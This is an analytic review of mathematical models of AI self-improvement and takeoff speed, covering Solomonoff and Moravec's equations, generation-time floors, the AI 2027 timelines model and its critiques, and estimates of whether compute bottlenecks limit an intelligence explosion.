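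In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a different kind of model and also finds that the time a gain takes to feed back into research limits how fast it can grow. The paper defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like R₀ for a disease. It measures how strongly a gain in AI capability boosts later research relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small gains amplify themselves. Greater research effort speeds this up, but only up to a point. If the number is 2 and a gain takes six months to return through a successor system, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however many chips and researchers a company adds. This result applies to small deviations from an existing trend, so it doesn't bound the trend itself.

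### Two early models of the loop

Putting AI labour into an equation for progress is not a recent idea. The series of ever-shorter doublings that Ord retells is a simplified version of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and it starts at 1. The variable x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI. Solomonoff chose the constant a, about 0.173, so that the cost of computing halves every four years when c is 1. When AI has doubled the community, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives

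dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes this behave like the power law with p = 2, so there is a singularity for every positive R, as Solomonoff noted. Solving the equation puts it at about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21 years for R = 0.01, slightly earlier than the dates printed in the paper. Reducing spending within the allowed range of R delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

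Growing research difficulty could prevent the singularity. Suppose each doubling of computing power per dollar took twice as much research labour as the one before. The second equation would become dx/dt = ac, and both c and x would grow only exponentially. Solomonoff's equations omit this growing difficulty, as well as any minimum time to design and manufacture new chips, so by the test in the previous section, the singularity is built into them.

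Solomonoff's practical claim is that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. He didn't ask readers to believe in the infinity, so the hundredfold claim needs a separate check.

With R at 0.1, c reaches 100 after 10.9 years. By then the cost of computing is halving every two weeks, which is hard to believe for manufactured hardware. If the cost can never halve faster than once a year, the singularity disappears, because computing power per dollar can then grow no faster than exponentially. But c still reaches 100 after 13.7 years, so the practical claim holds with a delay of less than three years.

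Moravec (1999) modeled the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a coming technological singularity in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In the model, V = e^W, where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of its computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades under Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, knowledge grows at the rate V, and there is a singularity. There is also a singularity if people keep working alongside the computers.

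Moravec then thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker links between V and W. Setting V = W gave exponential growth, but V = W² still gave a singularity, which evidently surprised Moravec. Weakening a suspect equation until the conclusion fails, and publishing where it fails, as Moravec did, is a good way to look for a deciding assumption. But all the variants assume that there is no lower limit on how long it takes to turn knowledge into faster machines, an assumption Ord later questioned.

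### How much a floor on generation time changes

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI vary widely in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the way companies train a model from scratch takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so these loops would probably soon run out of improvements.

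A floor on generation time is a strong argument against a literal singularity, which few modellers expect anyway. It does much less to rule out the large and rapid rise in capability that people worry about, because generation times may shrink a long way before they reach the floor.

Suppose the first trip around the loop takes a year, and each trip takes 10% less time than the one before and raises A by 10%. If trips can get arbitrarily short, infinitely many fit into ten years. If no trip can take less than a day, the loop reaches that floor after 56 trips, just before the end of the tenth year, and A then grows about 10¹⁵-fold a year. With a floor of a week, A ends up growing about 140-fold a year, and with a floor of a month, it only triples each year. None of these three cases has a singularity, but their growth rates differ so widely that the length of the floor matters much more than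 whether there is one.

Nobody can currently say what the minimum generation time is. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show how long a generation currently takes and whether that time is falling, but they wouldn't reveal the minimum in advance.

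Ord also sketches a trajectory that seems quite plausible if there is a floor. Growth starts as an exponential driven by human research, accelerates while automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. The faster exponential requires each trip around the loop to raise A by a constant percentage, an assumption Ord acknowledges. In the yearly sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, the percentage growth keeps rising even though the generation time never changes. If successive trips raised A by ever smaller percentages, growth at the floor would be slower than exponential. A modeller who includes a floor therefore still has to justify a functional form for how much each trip raises A.

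Growth can also be dangerous without continually accelerating, so Ord's theorem is not a result about safety. Ord's last example is a one-off speed-up. If human researchers alone would have produced the curve A(t), and AI makes everything happen ten times faster, the new curve is A(10t). Its shape is the same, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Capability that would have doubled every year now grows about a thousandfold each year. Safety research and legislation would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new level of capability, unless AI sped them up as well.

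### Reassuring models with the same fault

It is just as easy to build an equation that can't explode. In the research equation at the start of this section, suppose the number of researchers stays fixed:

dA/dt = (δL^λ)A^(1−β)

This is the power law again, with p = 1 − β. The model requires β to be above zero, so p is always below 1, and growth can't explode or even stay exponential. A one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth but doesn't change p.

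This example uses λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, chosen only for convenience. In both versions of the model, A starts at 1 and grows at the same initial speed. The exponent p is 0.5 with fixed labour and 1.3 if AI supplies the labour.

| Time in years | Fixed research labour | AI supplies the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 2,154 |
| 3.33 | 7.1 | infinite |

Both columns use the same values of λ and β. They differ only because the modeller assumed something different about L in each, and three months of data would hardly reveal the difference.

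Holding labour fixed is reasonable in a model of human research over a few years. Jones did not use the equation to predict stagnation, since in that theory a growing population keeps technology growing. But citing the fixed-labour result as evidence that AI can't cause an explosion is circular, because the model assumes that research labour doesn't grow along with AI, which is the point in dispute. Tadepalli shows that the same limit can apply to AI researchers. If AI learns to do more and more research tasks, but the work each unit of computing power does on a task never increases, the population of AI researchers is fixed, and even exponential growth is impossible in the long run.

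The alarming version needs equal scrutiny, because setting L = CA assumes that AI already does all the research and that a shortage of chips for experiments never holds it back. These assumptions do not guarantee an explosion, since β may still be larger than λ, but they exclude two things that could prevent one.

Economists have sometimes excluded explosive growth on purpose. Sandberg describes a paper in which Hakenes and Irmen set two conditions for a plausible model of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date, and it must not have started from zero at a finite date in the past. For the power law, the first condition rules out every exponent above 1 and the second rules out every exponent below 1. Together they leave only exponential growth, without using any data.

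Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding for all time. World population is a good example. Various researchers fitted it to a curve of the form C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. One such paper, from 1960, was titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The curve matched a long stretch of history, but population growth departed from it after about 1970. The impossibility of an infinite population was therefore no reason to reject the curve as a description of the past, though its forecasts were badly wrong within a generation.

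Enthusiasts can also build models whose assumptions rule out a singularity. In one model that Sandberg reviews, Kurzweil assumed that the resources for computation grow exponentially, regardless of how much knowledge the world has. The result was double exponential growth with no singularity. Sandberg points out that if knowledge had contributed to those resources at all, the equations would essentially have produced one.

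It is better to write an equation that allows progress either to accelerate or to slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with fixed research labour, then add a loop in which more efficient software makes AI more capable and more capable AI improves the software. They calculate the percentage change in the speed of progress when efficiency rises by 1%, adding the contributions of existing technology and AI labour. In the example above, existing technology contributes 1 − β = 0.5 and AI labour contributes λ = 0.8. The sum, 1.3, is more than 1, so progress accelerates. Without AI labour, the sum is 0.5 and progress slows down.

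Unlike the power law, this version allows the contributions to change as AI improves. A constant p also assumes that if progress is accelerating now, it will accelerate for ever. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" instead. Suppose training an AI system has two stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The sum of the contributions could be well above 1 at first and drop below 1 once the other stage used nearly all of the computing power. A measurement taken during the spurt would correctly show acceleration, but a modeller who put it into the power law would get a singularity.

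## Checking a forecast curve against rival curves: the AI 2027 timelines model

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of modeling the research behind AI progress, but the result then depends heavily on the curve they choose. The best-known example is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the year ends. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained why they found such a date plausible.

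The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Most of the later dispute was about this method.

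### How the curve reaches infinity

The timelines model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. It assumes that this task length, called the time horizon, first doubles in 4.5 months. That figure is a compromise between the doubling time since 2019, about seven months, and the doubling time since the start of 2024, roughly three and a half months.

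After that, the model allows every doubling to take 4.5 months, which gives an exponential, or each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more. Lifland gave these three cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. They disagreed more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. Lifland chose 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, to allow for the differences between METR's test tasks and real projects.

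Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Then n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches T₀/α and never exceeds it. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect this limit.

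The table gives the time needed to reach each forecaster's threshold from 15 minutes, before the model allows for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling compared with the last | 250 hours (10 doublings) | 20,000 hours (16.3 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 72 months | 168 months | never |
| Same length | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
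| 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the exponential curve, but less than eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who had read the model's code, gave a more extreme example. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings. These would take 161 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but in the faster case they delay the 250-hour threshold by only about 15 months, because after 36 doublings the next one takes three days. In the full simulation, which draws several inputs at random, the change moved the median arrival date for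 a superhuman coder to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

This curve is the power law dA/dt = kAᵖ in another form. On a power law, each doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) as long as the one before, so doublings that shorten by 10% correspond to a p of about 1.15. Any α above zero puts p above 1, which builds an infinite horizon at a finite date into the faster case. The model as a whole doesn't build in a superhuman coder in 2027, because both forecasters gave more than half their probability to the other cases and allowed wide ranges for the first doubling time and the threshold.

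### Curves that fit equally well

The original model kept α at exactly 10% in every run of the faster case. titotal objected that such an influential number should have had a range, and that the reasons for choosing 10% were weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the arithmetic is consistent with their guess. But titotal doubted the guess, because an amateur can often complete a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job requires experience, and because AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

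AI 2027 also cited the shrinking delay between training and releasing models as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but this is evidence against such growth. If older models waited longer for release, the time between finishing an old model and finishing a new one was longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looks on METR's graph. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

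When Lifland gave α a range in an update to the model, the median moved by only about a month. A small change is to be expected, because values above and below 10% shift the date in opposite directions. Whether doublings get shorter at all matters more, since removing the shortening raises the time to reach Lifland's threshold from 37 months to 73.

The data couldn't settle that question. METR's graph had 11 points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The first was the model's faster-than-exponential curve, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The second was an exponential with a squared term in the exponent. Like Ord's example of steadily rising monthly growth, it keeps speeding up but stays finite at every date. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the period with data, but by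 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each one by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
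| The AI 2027 faster case, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Exponential with a squared term | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters replied that they liked this part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it themselves. No superhuman coder had appeared by the middle of 2026, which counts against the first two rows, or at least against combining those curves with Jurkovic's threshold. The predictions in the other rows, which range from 2027 to never, remain possible.

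Lifland and Jurkovic's second method had a similar problem with a logistic curve. It began by forecasting when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They took that score to be about the level of the best human. It is hard to tell from early data where such a curve levels off. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached, so on that curve AI would never reach 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic set the ceiling at about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 made little difference. But every ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 is above 1.5, so this check couldn't have revealed the problem.

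The forecasters had grounds for a high ceiling, including METR's estimates of the best achievable scores. The curve had little influence because they had entered their own judgements of the date into the simulation. They later agreed that the RE-Bench step served no real purpose and dropped it.

### Running the model backwards

The calculations so far leave out AI's help with research, which the model adds in a separate step. It first counts how many months of progress a superhuman coder would require at the 2024 pace, then shortens that time as AI speeds up the work. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied the speed of AI software progress by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. This step applies to all three cases, so even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

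titotal tested it with a *backcast*, running the equations backwards from the start date and comparing the result with the past. The backcast put the pace of progress in 2022 at around 0.6 of the 2024 pace, which by titotal's calculation meant that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. But in the same document as the model, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%.

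The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) attributes the contradiction to a bug. The forecasters had estimates of the multiplier at the start and end of the period and needed a formula for the values in between. The published code raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each month of progress. Lifland had meant to apply that rule only to the extra speed due to AI, which is the multiplier minus one. The table compares the two versions for a case where reaching a superhuman coder takes 60 months of progress.

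| Months of progress from the start | Multiplier in the published code | Multiplier as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

A multiplier of 0.40 would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. The two formulas give the same values at the start and the end, so checking the code against the forecasters' stated estimates would not have exposed the mistake.

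Fixing the bug delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months, and the forecasters paid titotal $500 for the corrections. The fix and earlier changes, many of which came from another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to 30%. The largest earlier change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, accounted for about 13 months of the delay.

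Fixing the bug also changed which horizon curve seemed to fit the past. With the bug, the exponential case matched METR's older measurements reasonably well and the faster case matched them badly. After the fix, the faster case fit well, while the exponential fit worse than before. The forecasters attributed much of the good fit to luck, since they hadn't run a backcast before publishing. A backcast tests all the parts of a model together, so a bug outside the horizon curve could change how well each curve seemed to fit.

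### The case for a faster-than-exponential horizon

The forecasters rejected titotal's view that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support. They pointed out that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already assuming something about when AI will transform the job market, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This argument is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't help anyone choose between curves.

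The AI Futures Project gives two arguments for a faster-than-exponential curve. The main one, which METR researchers had also made, is that AI may become better than people at tasks of every length. If such a system succeeds at least 80% of the time however long a task takes a person, its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second argument suggests that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project thought faster-than-exponential growth deserved a higher probability than the 45% it had originally assigned.

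Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support from outside the group. It describes software projects in which AI can check its own work and keep trying. An AI system that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely, so each doubling should eventually be easier than the last. The post argues that progress on such tasks has already reached that stage. The argument covers only work that is easy to check, so it may not apply to the judgement calls in research.

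The argument from infinite horizons is sound if AI eventually becomes that good, but it supports less than the model assumes because it doesn't establish when the trend bends or how sharply. The horizon could grow exponentially for years first, which the forecasters consider conceivable but unlikely. The infinity also comes from measuring ability in human working time, and a system with an infinite horizon can still fail one task in five. The forecasters expect steady growth with effective compute, and no singularity, on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

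Even for short tasks, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a system improved at a steady rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the flat range and then slow down again. Someone who fitted a curve during the fast period could mistake it for the start of a singularity.

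The forecasters have a good answer to the 15-nanosecond test, which lowered the starting horizon but left the first doubling time at a value that no longer made sense. They argue that how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI already is. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, so that AI still takes 4.5 months to double its horizon when it gets to 15 minutes. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

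But the limit of T₀/α remains, and α is still a matter of judgement. Lifland tried to estimate it by comparing the difficulty of different steps without looking at what the answers implied for the curve. Comparing steps between hours and weeks made each doubling about 7% shorter than the last, while comparing steps between weeks and years made it 30% shorter. By Lifland's own intuitions, the curve bends too early and not sharply enough later. Lifland looked for a better function that was about as simple, didn't find one, and kept the old form for the next model, with a median α of 8%.

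### Later versions of the model

The *AI Futures Model* replaced both of the original methods in December 2025. It makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly when growth in computing power slows. With every input at its median, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Only the last year or so came from new parameter estimates, most of them about the horizon trend, so the disputed horizon curve had done less to make the old forecast early than other parts of the model had.

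The choice of curve still had a large effect on the new model's dates. The model's main milestone is the *automated coder*, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, found that switching to a pure exponential delayed this milestone by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubled every four months, however, the exponential gave 2030. A short doubling time can therefore offset most of the delay, and it will be hard to tell a fast exponential from a curve that bends upward using a few noisy measurements.

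Kwa, who wrote the eight-parameter alternative at METR, found an even wider range. Changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that parameter's value. By the definition used here, the parameter is a deciding one for any claim that coding will be automated this decade.

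In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend of recent years, so both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The shorter doubling times are based on measurements, but the lower threshold is a judgement that can't be checked against the horizon data.

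In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about the shape of the trend leads to vastly different dates. The group added revenue and coding uplift as alternative anchors, which happened to give similar dates, and its forecasters now put the most weight on uplift.

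Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, it would take 18 months. The choice of curve changes this forecast by three months because so few doublings remain. In the original model, it changed the forecast for Lifland's threshold by three years.

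The weak point is now the starting value. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift is 1.04, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift. From that value, an automated coder would be almost nine doublings, or 44 months, away. But a better study could narrow the range of starting values today, whereas nobody can yet measure how hard it is to go from a one-year horizon to a two-year one.

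### Grading the scenario

The forecasters also check *AI 2027* against events by working out, for each prediction they can measure, how fast events have moved compared with the scenario. In early 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which predictions they include and how they combine them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

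They changed the method between these two gradings, dropping some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They also left out one about the largest Chinese AI company's computing power because they had too little data. But they were open about their misses. China had not merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the story, and survey data showed no rise in how important the public thinks AI is. The story's gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to the seven months they measured.

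This is a respectable record for a detailed story written in April 2025, and it is a reason to take the story's near-term predictions seriously. It is much weaker evidence for the horizon curve, because the predictions about China, security and public opinion don't depend on that curve, and a pace score can't distinguish between curves that haven't diverged yet.

Suppose the horizon follows the original faster-than-exponential curve at 75% of the predicted pace. It grows from 15 minutes to 1.9 hours in 16 months. An ordinary exponential that doubles every 5.4 months does the same, and the two differ by only 8% halfway through that period, so a grader would give both the same score. But after 60 months, the first curve gives an infinite horizon, while the second gives a horizon of about three months of work.

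The best-known comparison with data didn't use the model's curve. The AI 2027 website showed a graph with a line on which each doubling was supposedly 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the line was only meant to give a rough idea of the forecast. Other members of the team had shared the graph, with new data points added, as modest evidence for the forecast.

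Critics also used the forecast graph. After *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, a commenter replied that the graph's line reached four hours by the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential model. The forecasters later found a bug in the line, which was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so GPT-5 was further below the line than it was below that path.

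That result would have been a weak test even of the right curve. The AI Futures Project noted that growth from 15 to 26 minutes implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about four months counting from when the forecasters published their forecasting model. The two measurements therefore support either the long-run trend or the fast one, depending on the start date.

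### Where the measurements run out

Only measurements at much longer horizons can separate the curves, and these are the hardest to make. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

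The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that its revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had worried that METR might give up on measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost ever more to build and to test on people. Without those measurements, nobody could tell whether the horizon was heading towards infinity or still growing exponentially.

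METR is still measuring capabilities, although the title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues describes them as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the human completion times for the much longer tasks in that update are estimates. If those estimates are too high or too low by an amount that grows with task length, the trend will appear to bend when it is straight, or look straight when it is bending.

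*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used the earlier data to examine how much errors in human times matter. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the recent rate of growth is much better established than the horizon of any particular model.

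METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could still bias the doubling time. These people would have finished sooner than a typical engineer, making long tasks look shorter than they are and the horizon's growth look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

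## Measuring the parameters that decide whether takeoff accelerates

A curve fitted to time horizons shows how fast AI abilities have grown, but not whether AI research can speed itself up. To find that out, researchers have tried to measure the parameters of the research equation directly. The equation has two exponents, λ for the return to extra researchers and β for ideas getting harder to find. Economists combine them into the *returns ratio*, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Once AI supplies the labour, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

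This condition ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, the result would also depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

### Three conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace labour in the research equation with research effort, F, which a company produces from research computing power K and labour L:

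dA/dt = θA^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula for F would divide by zero, so its limit, K^γ L^(1−γ), replaces it.

The table shows how much research effort a company gets from extra labour if K stays at 1 and γ is 0.5.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
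|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

Adding labour keeps increasing effort without limit if σ is 1 or more, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, and they work out when A grows explosively. They write the exponent of A as φ, which equals 1 − β, so in the notation used so far their conditions are:

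| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ above 1 | λ > β, so r > 1 |

If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips no longer matters and the earlier condition applies again. If σ equals 1, extra labour counts only in part. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

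A modeller can easily build in either answer. Leaving experiments out of the equation gives the same condition for an explosion as assuming that σ is above 1. The standard research equation requires β to be positive, so setting σ below 1 in it rules out an explosion whatever the other parameters are. A modeller who wants to avoid assuming the answer has to leave σ open and look for data.

### One data set, opposite answers

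Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how AI companies spend their money. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power. A company that minimises its costs will then use 2^σ times as much computing power per researcher, which is four times as much if σ is 2 but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. In logarithms this is a straight line whose slope is σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/q) + constant

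H is the number of staff, w is their wage and q is the price of a unit of computing power.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where those exist, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing power is the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using.

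Data on research compute was the hardest to find. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated research compute for every company and year by dividing estimates of training compute by three.

The regression gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

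There is a good objection to this equation. As a company's best models get larger, its experiments have to get larger too, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The number of experiments a company can afford is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The regression becomes

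ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/q) + (1 − σ) ln(training compute) + constant

and it gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computing power and the other uses the price of a whole frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. Frontier experiments grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which is how buyers treat something they can't do without.

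The frontier version also explains more of the variation in research compute per employee, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, but this is weak evidence for it because the regression partly explains training compute with itself. Research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so the left-hand side of the equation is the logarithm of a third of training compute per employee, and training compute is also on the right-hand side. If staff numbers had never changed, the regression would have fitted perfectly and implied perfect complements, whatever the companies had actually done with their research compute.

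The assumed ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed at any company. The estimate of σ therefore depends on how staff numbers moved with relative wages, not on any observations of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. They also note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ. This would be a sensible test if research compute were measured independently, but it is hard to interpret when one series is calculated from the other.

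The raw-compute estimate isn't robust either. σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that is decisive in their theory.

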